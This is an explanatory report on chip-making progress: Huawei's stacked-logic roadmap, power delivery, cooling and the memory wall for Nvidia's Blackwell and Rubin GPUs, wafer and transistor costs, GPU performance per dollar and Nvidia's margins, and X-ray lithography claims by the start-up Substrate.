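Moore's law gives a rate that anyone can check, while the tau scaling law is closer to a design principle, though Huawei has attached targets to it. TechSoda lists planned CPU clock rates of 3.1 GHz in 2026, 3.39 in 2027, 3.71 in 2028 and 4.0 in 2029, or growth of about 9% a year. He Tingbo writes that tau is "a time scaling law, not an energy law", so designers save power only if they use the time they gain to lower the voltage.

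The principle behind LogicFolding is old, but contacts 1.5 µm apart in a processor on general sale are new. STEEL Team and colleagues note that the rest of the industry calls the same idea system-technology co-optimization, and imec had published its CMOS 2.0 proposal the year before. TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* finds "little new here" and points to rising costs, heat and the need for new design software. But Downing relays a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm will license the patents behind LogicFolding. Qualcomm can buy TSMC's best processes, so the method may be useful even to companies with access to EUV.

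### Huawei's plans to 2031

Huawei's target for 2031 is 295 million transistors per square millimeter (MTr/mm²) of chip footprint. By the industry's formula, the Kirin 9050 Pro has about 175 MTr/mm², or 88 in each of its two layers. In the roadmap shown by STEEL Team and colleagues, density grows only 5% a year to reach 215 MTr/mm² in 2030, then jumps 37% in 2031. They think the jump implies a third layer of logic, some use of EUV, or much finer patterning with SMIC's existing machines.

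A third layer would provide most of the increase needed to reach the target density. Three layers like those in the Kirin 9050 Pro would give about 263 MTr/mm², so each would need to be only 12% denser to reach the target. With two layers, each would need 148 MTr/mm². STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that SMIC's next process could reach 138 MTr/mm² without EUV and the one after it 164, but each would be harder and more expensive to make than the last. TrendForce reports that Huawei expects packages with three or more active layers over the next decade. All three dies would have to work for the stack to work, and the middle layer would be the hardest to cool.

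Export controls are less of an obstacle to stacking than to lithography. B.W. Yang, a professor at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, told TechSoda that machines for placing single dies are under strict controls but whole-wafer machines, a speciality of the Austrian company EV Group, are easier to get. The Chinese toolmakers Naura and Piotech already supply equipment for 1.5 µm contacts.

Huawei also wants to use the method in AI chips. Futurum Group's *Does Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership* describes Huawei's Ascend accelerators as the other product line for the tau scaling law, along with a new system of links between chips. Huawei may accept a high cost for these accelerators because it can't buy denser chips from TSMC. But He Tingbo's measurements all come from phone chips, which are far smaller than an Ascend and draw far less power.

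### Stacking transistors within one wafer

Hybrid bonding joins two finished wafers. In a CFET, the maker stacks the two types of transistor while still building the wafer. The layers are tens of nanometres apart, so a CFET can split a single logic gate between them, which no bonding method can do. IBM's research designs suggest a density gain of 1.5 to 2 times, about the same as adding a second layer by bonding, but on one wafer instead of two. The CFET could therefore make each transistor cheaper if its yield is good, whereas a bonded stack uses at least as much silicon per transistor as a flat chip. A maker could also bond wafers of CFETs together.

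In monolithic 3D, a maker builds a complete second layer of transistors and wiring on top of the first. Lithography aligns each layer to the one below, so the vertical connections can be much finer than bonded contacts. The main obstacle is that ordinary silicon transistors need processing steps at around 1,000°C, but the copper wiring underneath can stand only about 400°C. Researchers therefore try other materials for the upper layers. A group at Stanford had a foundry build a chip with carbon nanotube transistors and a new type of memory above ordinary silicon. According to trackr.live's *Two Ways to Go Vertical*, the chip delivered more computing with less energy per operation, but it used 90 nm and 130 nm processes, and nobody has yet made nanotube transistors behave consistently across a full 300 mm production wafer.

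## Do heat and memory limit what a bigger chip can deliver?

A chip reaches its peak rating only if power, cooling and memory all keep up with its arithmetic circuits. Power supply and cooling have roughly kept up, at growing expense, but memory has not. For example, a GPU generating text for a single user can leave more than 99% of its rated FP4 output unused.

### Why power keeps rising

Most of a busy processor's power goes into switching. The full formula adds activity to the three factors that determined the power of Huawei's phone chip:

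**dynamic power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency**

Activity is the share of the chip's capacitance that charges in an average clock cycle. Smaller transistors have less capacitance, but a new chip has more of them. Lowering the voltage would reduce power the most, but leakage current has nearly stopped voltage from falling. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026) puts the supply voltage at about 1 volt at the 90 nm node and 0.6 to 0.8 volts at 5 nm. Eight generations of Dennard scaling would have lowered it to about 0.07 volts, barely enough to change a transistor's current tenfold. The actual voltage drop reduced power by a factor of 1.6 to 2.8, while a drop to 0.07 volts would have reduced it by a factor of more than 200.

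The power rating of Nvidia's top GPUs rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts for the B300 in 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit a growth rate of 8.6% a year to this series, compared with 68.7% for 16-bit output. On a logarithmic scale, higher power accounts for about a sixth of the growth in output, and more computation per joule accounts for the rest.

Rubin's power is far above this trend. Nvidia assumes 1,800 watts per GPU in the footnotes of a June 2026 datasheet. Chu and colleagues report that 1,800 watts is the efficient setting and that the same hardware can draw up to 2,300. At 8.6% a year, power would have taken six years to rise from 1,100 watts to 1,800, and nine to reach 2,300. The extra power mainly improves performance in the short number formats. Rubin's 16-bit rate is 1.6 times Blackwell's, but its maximum power is 1.6 to 2.3 times as high, so by these ratings it does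 no more 16-bit work per watt than Blackwell. Rubin may draw less than its maximum on such work, which would make the comparison more favorable to it.

The last few hundred watts add little speed, because a faster clock also needs a higher voltage. If voltage rises in proportion to frequency, power grows with the cube of frequency, and going from 1,800 to 2,300 watts makes the chip only about 8% faster. Chu and colleagues say several large customers ran earlier GPUs below their maximum for this reason. Nvidia says operators can fit up to 40% more Rubin GPUs into the same power budget at efficient settings, with "minimal impact" on performance. By the cube rule, each GPU would lose about 11% of its speed, and the site's total computing speed would rise by 25%.

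### Getting the heat out and the current in

Cooling depends on heat flux, the power that leaves each unit of area. At 2,300 watts, Rubin's 1,600 mm² of compute silicon would give off about 140 watts per square centimetre, or about 115 after subtracting the memory's share of the power. An H100 at 700 watts gives off 86, and a kitchen hotplate less than 10. Some spots on a die run much hotter than the average. Wccftech's *Frore Systems Demos Liquidjet Coldplate With Up To 1950W TDP Cooling* describes a metal plate with internal liquid channels that can remove 600 watts per square centimetre at a hotspot. That figure comes from a vendor's demonstration, and a whole package with that heat flux would be much harder to cool.

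Liquid makes these levels manageable because it carries far more heat than the same volume of air. According to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, the coolant enters a Rubin system at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. With that 10-degree rise, removing 2,300 watts takes about 3.5 litres of coolant a minute, compared with about 11,500 litres of air. Liquid removed about 85% of the heat in Blackwell's compute trays, and Rubin's racks have no fans. Nvidia also narrowed the spacing of the channels in the cold plate from 150 to 100 micrometres, which gives the liquid more surface from which to absorb heat.

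Supplying the current may be the harder problem. Rubin draws 2,300 watts at about 1 volt, which takes about 2,300 amperes. Zahner and colleagues cite projections that processors would reach 2,000 amperes by 2028, so Rubin is about two years ahead of them. The power lost in a conductor is the square of the current times the resistance, so at Rubin's current a path of 50 millionths of an ohm would lose 265 watts. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, so engineers keep the voltage high until close to the chip. Chu and colleagues calculate that feeding Rubin's circuit board at 50 volts instead of 12 cuts the loss on that stretch about 17-fold.

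The regulators that make the final step down in voltage usually sit beside the package. Placing them underneath shortens the path the current takes. In simulations by Zahner and colleagues, this nearly halved the inductance, which resists sudden changes in current. Lower inductance matters because a GPU's demand can jump by 2,000 amperes in a microsecond, while its voltage should stay within 5 to 10% of the target. *A Comprehensive Design Framework for Vertical Power Delivery in High-Performance Computing* (2026) gives the H100's current density as 0.8 amperes per square millimetre. Rubin's is about 1.4 at full power, and Zahner and colleagues cite projections of 3 or more. At 3, a package with Rubin's silicon area could draw 4,800 amperes, about twice what Rubin draws at full power. But regulators under the package also need cooling, and they are hard to reach there.

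None of this sets a fixed limit on how much power one package can draw. The site's electricity supply is a firmer constraint. Nvidia lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2,500 watts for each GPU and its supporting equipment.

### Dark silicon

If a chip would exceed its power limit with all its circuits running, some must stay off or run slowly. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon. The end of voltage scaling made dark silicon grow quickly while density still doubled with each generation. Even at the same clock rate, a next-generation die with all its circuits running would have used 1.4 times the power, so about 30% of it had to stay off.

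Slower density growth has eased this problem. TSMC's 2nm process fits 1.15 times as many transistors into a typical chip as N3E and uses about 30% less power at the same speed. A full die could therefore keep every transistor on and still run cooler, using 1.15 × 0.70 ≈ 0.81 times as much power as before. Designers have instead used the savings for faster clocks and wider tensor cores.

Parts of a GPU are idle anyway. Its FP64 units do nothing during most AI work, and most SRAM cells hold data without switching. This makes specialised circuits more attractive, since an unused one takes up area but needs little power. Chips on the same board also have to share limited power. Chu and colleagues describe a Rubin board with 4,800 watts for two GPUs and a processor. When each GPU draws 2,300 watts, only 200 watts remain for the processor. It can speed up when the GPUs need less.

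### The memory wall

A GPU has to fetch most of its data from HBM, at a rate limited by its memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the bandwidth of Nvidia's top GPUs doubled every 2.68 years, while their 16-bit computing speed doubled every 1.32 years. The number of operations a GPU can do for each byte it reads therefore doubled about every 2.6 years. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall.

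Whether it matters depends on a program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does per byte read from memory. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use the standard "roofline" formula:

**highest possible FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and bandwidth × arithmetic intensity**

A program can reach the chip's peak rate only if its intensity is at least that rate divided by the memory bandwidth. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* gives a bandwidth of about 8 terabytes per second (TB/s) for Blackwell Ultra, and Blackwell has the same bandwidth. Nvidia announced 22 TB/s for Rubin, but its product page now lists 19.2 TB/s. Chu and colleagues had reported in February 2026 that memory makers were struggling to reach the required speed.

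| Per GPU, dense arithmetic | Blackwell | Rubin, as announced | Rubin, as now listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 peak | 10 PFLOP/s | 35 PFLOP/s | 35 PFLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Operations per byte needed for the FP4 peak | 1,250 | 1,590 | 1,820 |
| Operations per byte needed for the 16-bit peak | 310 | 180 | 210 |

The last row shows that Rubin's memory bandwidth grew faster than its 16-bit computing rate, so 16-bit work is now easier to supply with data. The gap between computing rate and bandwidth widened only in the formats where Nvidia doubled the width of the tensor cores.

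### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes (GB) if each parameter is stored in 4 bits. For each token, the chip does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 140 billion operations.

When a user submits a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the chip can process them together and use each weight 8,000 times after reading it. That is 16,000 operations for each half-byte weight, or 32,000 per byte, far more than either GPU needs to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. At its peak rate, Blackwell would take 0.11 seconds to do the arithmetic and only 0.004 seconds to read the weights. Training also processes thousands of tokens at once, so it can use the arithmetic circuits well.

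The answer is generated one token at a time because each new token depends on the one before. For each token, the chip must read all 35 GB of weights and do 140 billion operations, or 4 per byte. Blackwell can read the weights 229 times a second, so it generates at most 229 tokens a second. That takes 32 trillion operations a second, 0.3% of its peak. Rubin's peak is 3.5 times as high, but its memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s would let it generate tokens only 2.4 times as fast.

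Serving many users together in a batch lets the chip read each weight once and use it for every user. With 313 users, Blackwell would reach 1,250 operations per byte if it had to read only the weights. But each user also has a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token, and the chip has to reread it for each new token. Patel and Singh calculate that with 16-bit numbers, the cache for Llama 3 70B, a model of this size, takes 1.3 GB at 4,000 tokens and 43 GB at 128,000.

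These caches use up both memory capacity and bandwidth. Blackwell's 192 GB holds the weights and about 117 caches of 1.3 GB. With that many users, the chip does about 150 billion operations for each one, including attention, and reads all 192 GB, which comes to 92 operations per byte. It reaches about 7% of its peak, compared with 0.3% for one user. Storing the caches in fewer bits would raise this share, and longer conversations would lower it.

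### How much of the peak do operators use?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, published detailed figures for its V3 model in 2025. It trained the model on H800 GPUs, versions of the H100 with slower links. The GPUs reached about 39% of their peak 16-bit rate during training. But DeepSeek did most of the matrix arithmetic in FP8, which has twice the peak rate, so they reached only about 19% of the FP8 peak.

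DeepSeek's public chat service used a smaller share of its GPUs' peak speed. A server with eight GPUs generated an average of 14,800 tokens a second. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so each GPU performed about 137 trillion operations per second, or 7% of its FP8 peak. Attention adds more operations and could double that share. The same calculation gives about 15% for reading prompts, excluding attention and the tokens whose results DeepSeek had already stored. These figures are averages over a day of real traffic, including quiet hours, and DeepSeek had tuned its software closely to the hardware. Newer GPUs need more operations per byte to reach their peak in short number formats, so similar software would probably use a smaller share of that peak.

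### Faster memory outside the chip

HBM4, the memory in Rubin, doubles the number of data connections per stack to 2,048. A stack delivers about 2 TB/s at the standard 8 gigabits per second per connection and 2.56 TB/s at 10 gigabits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia wants 10Gbps HBM4 to blunt AMD’s MI450, report claims*. Later generations can also add connections or speed, but at a higher price. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, found that HBM's cost per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth each rose 1.35-fold from 2023 to 2025, while both fell for ordinary DRAM. They also note that DRAM dies will take more than ten years to quadruple their capacity from the 2014 level, compared with three to six years for earlier fourfold gains.

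Memory bandwidth also takes power. Ma and Patterson estimate 40 watts for an HBM4 stack that delivers 1.6 TB/s, so Rubin's 19.2 TB/s would take about 470 watts, at least a fifth of its total power. Ten times the bandwidth at the same energy per bit would take about 4,700 watts for memory alone.

Stacking memory on logic shortens the path data travels between them. According to Ma and Patterson, putting the compute circuits into the base die of an HBM stack would keep the bandwidth the same but cut the power for moving data by a factor of two to three. Custom stacks with denser connections could also raise the bandwidth. *Tri-Stack-PIM* (2026) proposes such a design with hybrid bonding and keeps most of the logic out of the DRAM dies, because DRAM processes make poor logic. Heat is the main obstacle, as it is for folded logic. To limit it, Ma and Patterson suggest running the compute circuits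 slowly at a low voltage, which sacrifices little performance when the circuits would otherwise wait for data.

One proposal for increasing capacity is to use stacks of flash memory. A stack could hold 512 GB instead of 48 GB at the same read speed, though it may need twice the power. Flash has a long read delay and wears out when rewritten, so it suits a model's fixed weights better than its constantly changing caches. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026) also describes power and heat as the main challenge, but not as a fundamental limit.

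### More SRAM, and chips for one phase

SRAM on the die is much faster than HBM but takes up expensive silicon. At the 38 megabits per square millimetre of TSMC's 2nm process, storing the 35 GB model would take about 7,400 mm² of SRAM, or nine dies of 800 mm². If SRAM density had doubled every two years since the 5nm process of 2020, two dies would be enough. SRAM's cost per bit has sometimes risen, as it did from N5 to N3E, when wafers became more expensive but SRAM cells didn't shrink. Ma and Patterson point out that Cerebras and Groq, another company that relied on SRAM alone, both had to add external DRAM as models outgrew their chips.

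Nvidia now uses Groq's approach for part of the work. Hashrate Index lists a rack of 256 Groq 3 chips with a total of 128 GB of SRAM and 40,000 TB/s of bandwidth. Each chip has about eight times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU but only half a gigabyte of memory. According to StorageReview, the Groq chips handle the feed-forward layers, which have fixed weights, while Rubin GPUs handle attention and its growing caches.

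Processing prompts requires the opposite kind of chip, with plenty of computing power and cheaper memory. Nvidia designed Rubin CPX this way, using the type of memory found in gaming cards. Chu and colleagues report that rising prices for ordinary memory have since removed much of the saving, and that Nvidia has looked at versions with HBM. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) proposes putting both kinds of die into one package. Splitting the work between specialized chips works best when the mix of prompts and answers is predictable, because a chip built for one phase is of little use in the other.

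### How far peak FLOP/s overstates progress

Shorter number formats have helped memory too, because a chip can fetch four 4-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one 16-bit number. Comparing the P100 of 2016 with Rubin shows how much ground this made up:

| | P100 (2016) | Rubin (2026) | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rate | 21 TFLOP/s (FP16) | 35,000 TFLOP/s (FP4) | 1,700× | 0.9 years |
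| Numbers read from memory per second | 0.37 trillion (16-bit) | 38 trillion (4-bit) | 105× | 1.5 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.73 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 26× | 2.1 years |

For text generation with one user, the second row is the better guide, and the peak rate overstates ten years of progress about 16-fold. The overstatement is much smaller for training. It is twofold if developers use 20% of the peak rate with a short number format, compared with 40% with a longer one.

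Most services both read prompts and write answers. If a service on Blackwell spends half its time on each, Rubin would speed up the reading by up to 3.5 times and the writing by 2.4 times. The service as a whole would run about 2.8 times as fast, so the increase in peak rate would overstate the gain by roughly a quarter.

Nvidia projects a much larger gain, up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell on one large model. A single GPU's peak rate and bandwidth per watt have grown far less than that. The comparison covers whole racks and includes improvements in links and software. It also depends on how fast each user's answer must arrive. At a speed close to Blackwell's limit, Blackwell can serve only a few users at once, while a somewhat faster system can serve many more. A tenfold gain is therefore possible at that speed, but the gain should be smaller for customers who accept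 slower answers.

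## Does more computing per chip also mean cheaper computing?

Computing has become cheaper, but more slowly than chips have become faster. For Nvidia's top GPUs, 16-bit performance per dollar grew about 37% a year from 2007 to 2025, while performance per chip grew 69%. Cheaper transistors used to provide much of the saving. The cost per transistor has barely fallen since TSMC's 7nm process, and it may rise from 2nm onwards.

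### What a transistor costs

Foundries charge by the wafer, so the cost of a transistor is the price of a wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. SemiMedia puts the price of a wafer at around $2,000 for the 90nm process in 2004 and $10,000 for 7nm, which TSMC introduced in 2018. The price therefore rose about 12% a year, or 26% every two years. If density doubles every two years, a transistor becomes 37% cheaper over each two-year period (1.26 ÷ 2 = 0.63) and costs a tenth as much after ten years.

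Wafer prices have since risen about as fast as density, or faster. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, so all the prices below are estimates or rumours, and large customers such as Apple probably pay less than others. The density gains are TSMC's figures for a mixed chip.

| Step | Wafer price | Price change | Density gain | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | $10,000 to $16,000 | +60% | 1.5–1.7× | −6% to +7% |
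| N5 to N3E | $16,000 to $20,000 | +25% | 1.3× | −4% |
| N3E to N2, low estimate | $20,000 to $22,000–24,000 | +10–20% | 1.15× | −4% to +4% |
| N3E to N2, high estimate | $20,000 to $30,000 | +50% | 1.15× | +30% |
| N2P to A16, rumoured price | $30,000 to $45,000 | +50% | 1.07–1.10× | +36% to +40% |
| N2 to A14, rumoured price | $30,000 to $45,000 | +50% | 1.2× | +25% |

The 3nm wafer price is the easiest to check. TSMC's revenue from 3nm wafers in 2025 was about $25.6 billion. Dividing that by SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.185 million wafers shipped, quoted by Epoch AI, gives about $21,600 per wafer. Epoch AI's own estimate is $17,000 to $22,000.

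Wafer prices for 2nm and later are much less certain. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* cites the Taiwanese newspaper China Times for prices of up to $30,000 for N2 and up to $45,000 for A16. TechSpot's *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* gives the same upper limit for A14. PhoneArena instead reported that N2 would cost only 10 to 20% more than 3nm.

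Both N2 reports may be roughly right, because 3nm has become more expensive. 董 wrote in *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* (August 2026) that N2 wafers start at $30,000 and cost 10 to 20% more than N3 wafers, which would put N3 at $25,000 to $27,000. TSMC had just raised some 3nm prices by up to 15%, which would bring them to $23,000 to $25,000. According to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026), TSMC was making up to 175,000 3nm wafers a month and still couldn't meet demand.

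A 3nm transistor therefore became up to 15% more expensive without any change in the technology. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that foundries have told chip designers to expect price increases of 10% to more than 20% in 2027. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) gives a basic increase of 5 to 10% for TSMC's advanced processes, plus 10 to 15% for customers who want more capacity for AI and server chips than they first ordered.

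### Has the cost per transistor stopped falling?

Analysts disagree about when the cost per transistor stopped falling. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the 3D chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that the decline had ended at the 28nm node. In an article for Semiconductor Digest, he cites Milind Shah of Google, who said in 2023 that the cost had stalled at 28nm and "remains flat gen over gen". According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Shah's data show a slight increase since 2012. Or-Bach has an interest in the question because his company promotes stacking as an alternative to shrinking, but Google buys many chips and would benefit from cheaper transistors.

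*Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) finds that the cost per transistor was flat or fell slightly up to N3E and rises from N2 onwards. In Bajarin's model, a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 on N5 and about $11 on A16, though he is more certain that the cost rises than of how much. One reason is that a factory for 50,000 wafers a month costs $28 to $30 billion for N2 and A16, compared with $16 billion for N5. Chipmakers can also reuse less of their old equipment, because nanosheets and backside power need different machines.

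Factory cost alone can't explain a doubling. It rises 1.75- to 1.9-fold, while a typical chip becomes 1.6 times as dense from N5 to A16, so factory cost per transistor rises by only 9 to 17%. The rest of Bajarin's increase must come from lower yields, other production costs or a higher margin for TSMC. If A16 wafers cost much less than the rumoured $45,000, the increase will be smaller.

The answer also depends on the kind of circuit (N3E's densest logic is about 20% cheaper per transistor than N5's) and on how many chips a company sells. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, describes an analysis in which the cost per transistor still fell substantially for a product selling 100 million units but was much flatter for one selling 300,000. Design and masks cost the same however many chips are sold, so they add more to the cost of each chip at low volumes. AI chips sell in volumes between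 these two. Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell GPUs.

None of these analysts thinks the cost per transistor is still falling nearly as fast as it once did. There is fairly good evidence that it has been flat since 7nm, but the evidence that it has risen steeply depends mostly on rumoured prices.

### Why this matters little for the price of a GPU

Transistors make up a surprisingly small part of what an AI chip costs. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the manufacturing cost of a Blackwell GPU:

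| Part of the B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| HBM, 192 GB | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost when packaging fails | about $1,000 |
| Two compute dies | $900 |
| Power parts, circuit board, assembly and testing | about $500 |

To estimate the cost of the dies, Epoch AI assumes a wafer price of $17,000 and a yield of about 60%. About 38 of the 64 dies on a wafer then work, so each working die costs around $440 and a pair costs $885.

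The B200 sells for $30,000 to $40,000. If the cost per transistor doubled, its two logic dies would cost about $900 more, or 3% of the lower price. If memory prices doubled, the chip's memory would cost $2,900 more. For AI chips from the four largest American designers, memory's share of component cost rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the share of logic dies stayed at 13 to 14%.

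Makers of cheap chips have a harder time with rising wafer prices. TechSpot reports that some Taiwanese designers may drop products if customers won't share the cost. Bajarin thinks that without AI, the end of falling transistor costs would probably have slowed the development of new processes much more.

### Performance per dollar

The launch price of Nvidia's top GPUs grew 22.7% a year from 2007 to 2025, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found. Dividing the growth in 16-bit performance by the growth in price gives the growth in performance per dollar:

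1.687 ÷ 1.227 = 1.375

That is about 37% a year, or a doubling every 2.2 years. On a logarithmic scale, higher prices cancelled out two fifths of the growth in performance. Inflation averaged about 2.5% a year over the period, so growth in constant dollars was closer to 41% a year. The price data are weak because Nvidia rarely publishes official prices for these GPUs and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs in their dataset out of the per-dollar analysis.

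Epoch AI avoids part of this problem by looking at the chips that companies actually bought. It estimates that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, but the growth was uneven. It was only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most buyers were still getting H100s, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as they switched to Blackwell. The estimate is very uncertain because the data include only one such switch, and its 90% interval of 36 to 66% a year includes the long-run rate for top GPUs.

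Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits, so a chip that doubles its rate by halving the bits shows no improvement. Other comparisons count that doubling as a gain. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the H100 cost six times as much as the P100 of 2016 but does 17 times as much computation per dollar. The figure of 17 fits only if the H100 runs at 8 bits, because at 16 bits it is 47 times as fast as the P100, which makes the gain per dollar about eightfold.

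Slower density growth hasn't visibly slowed these gains so far. An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 found that FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, or every 2.95 years for the top GPUs. The more recent rates are at least as fast, though they include tensor cores.

### How margins distort the trend

Buyers pay Nvidia's price, which includes its profit. With the margin expressed as a share of the price:

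**price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − margin)**

Suppose engineers halve the cost of producing a given amount of computing while the seller's margin rises from 70% to 85%. The price goes from 3.3 times the old cost to 6.7 times the new one, so buyers pay the same as before. If the margin later returns to 70%, the price halves without any new technology.

Something like this may have happened on a smaller scale between the H100 and the B200. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* puts the margin on the H100 above 85%, so at its 2023 price of $30,000 it cost less than $4,500 to make. Per PFLOP/s at 16 bits:

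- Price fell from $30,000 to about $14,000, a 2.1-fold improvement.
- Manufacturing cost fell from at most $4,500 to about $2,600, an improvement of at most 1.8-fold.

The rest of the improvement came from a lower margin. But the two margins are separate estimates, and a small error in either would change the result. Both estimates also leave out research, software and the servers that Nvidia sells with its chips.

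Margins also explain why the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves look so cheap. These are Epoch AI's figures for late 2025:

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 1.8 |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2.3 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.4 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 |

Epoch AI uses the price customers pay for Nvidia's chips. Google and Amazon didn't sell their chips, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners, which includes the partners' profit but none for Google or Amazon. If Nvidia's Blackwell were priced at its manufacturing cost of $6,400, it would score between 8 and 11, well above the TPU. Google's advantage therefore comes mostly from not paying Nvidia's margin.

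Google does save money this way, but the saving isn't evidence of better hardware. A company can get this saving only once, when it switches to its own chips. Google has recently begun selling TPUs to other companies, and Epoch AI plans to include the prices those customers pay.

### Energy per operation

The electricity needed for each operation has fallen faster than the hardware cost per operation, at least for Nvidia's top GPUs. Their FP16 output per watt grew 55.4% a year, which at a constant electricity price cut the energy cost of an operation by 36% a year, while its share of the purchase price fell by 27% a year. Epoch AI's overview covers more makers and finds that energy and hardware costs per operation improved at about the same rate. It puts the gain in energy efficiency at roughly 40% a year but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies only 29%.

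Electricity still costs less than the chip itself. If a Blackwell GPU and its share of the site's equipment draw 2 kilowatts, and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for four years of continuous use would cost about $5,600, or 16% of a $35,000 purchase price.

Even so, lower energy use can justify a process whose transistors cost more. If N2's power saving of up to 30% cut the total electricity bill by only 15%, the buyer would save $840 over four years. Raising the cost of $900 worth of compute dies by 30%, the high estimate for N2, would add $270. The buyer would come out ahead as long as Nvidia raised its price by less than the $840 saved.

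### Fewer packages, nearly as much silicon

Putting more silicon into each package reduces the number of packages a buyer needs, but it saves little of what goes into them. At 16 bits, 40,000 Blackwell GPUs match the peak rate of 100,000 H100s:

| | H100 | Blackwell | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 100,000 | 40,000 | −60% |
| Compute silicon | 81 m² | 64 m² | −21% |
| HBM | 8.0 million GB | 7.7 million GB | −4% |

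The buyer saves on everything each package needs, such as circuit boards, network connections and rack space. These savings don't show up in performance per dollar of chips, because chip prices don't include servers, networks or buildings.

Larger packages can waste more when assembly fails. Epoch AI's cost figures for the two-die B200 imply that about 79% of packages work. If making a four-die package were like making two B200s that both had to work, 63% would succeed, and the loss for each pair of dies would rise from $1,000 to about $2,300. If the yield were instead the 98% that TSMC now reports for its 5.5-reticle packages, the loss would stay below $200.

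## Could other ways of making chips bring sudden or uneven gains?

New manufacturing methods could make progress less steady, but probably not before the end of this decade. Most candidates would make chips cheaper or more plentiful before making them denser. There are better past examples of sudden delays than of sudden gains.

### Three kinds of uneven progress

Progress can be uneven over time, with plateaus and jumps, or between makers or countries. It can also be uneven between measures. For example, TSMC's SRAM cell stayed the same size from N5 to N2 while logic kept shrinking, and peak output grew much faster than memory bandwidth.

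EUV lithography brought a sudden drop in the wavelength of light used to print chips, but density rose much more smoothly. Researchers printed the first patterns with EUV light in the 1980s, and around 2000 chipmakers hoped to use it within the decade. Samsung and TSMC didn't start volume production with it until 2018 and 2019, mainly because the light source was too weak. The finest layers of leading chips therefore used 193 nm light for about 15 years, until EUV cut the wavelength 14-fold in one step. Chipmakers kept raising density in the meantime with multiple patterning, and TSMC made its first 7nm chips without EUV. N5, TSMC's first process to use EUV on many layers, raised logic density by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, and growth has been slower since.

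Intel's 10nm process is an example of the third kind. Intel began making 14nm chips in 2014 and planned to follow them with 10nm about two years later, but volume production of 10nm chips didn't begin until 2019. Intel had tried to raise logic density 2.7-fold in one step, from 37.5 to 100.8 MTr/mm², using up to four rounds of patterning per layer and several new materials. Averaged over the five years, density still doubled every 3.5 years. But TSMC's 7nm process came out during the delay, Intel lost a lead it had held for decades, and AMD, whose chips TSMC made, took market share from Intel.

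### X-ray lithography

X-rays can print finer features than EUV light because their wavelengths are shorter. According to *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025), MIT researchers made devices with X-ray lithography in 1972, and IBM used it to build chips in the 1990s. Chipmakers lost interest because lithography at longer wavelengths kept improving, and because X-rays are hard to focus and bright sources usually need a large particle accelerator.

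Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, says it has solved enough of these problems to print every layer of a 2nm or 1nm chip in a single exposure. It generates the X-rays with an accelerator and has kept most other details secret. In October 2025 it released images of lines 12 nm wide, with gaps of 13 nm between the ends of neighbouring lines, and of randomly placed holes at a minimum pitch of 30 nm.

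The narrow gaps are impressive because chipmakers often need an extra patterning step to cut lines that cleanly. Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm class chipmaking with particle accelerators* concludes that the tool already beats ordinary EUV machines in a single exposure, if the images are real laboratory results. But the lines are 24 nm apart, so their pitch is 36 nm. Intel's 18A process supports a pitch of 32 nm, and Patel and colleagues put the target for 2nm to 1nm processes at 20 to 22 nm. Published High-NA EUV results are also tighter. imec's *High NA EUV lithography* reports lines at a pitch of 16 nm and holes at 24 nm, each from one exposure. Substrate may not have been aiming for its tightest pitch, but its images don't yet support its claim to match High-NA.

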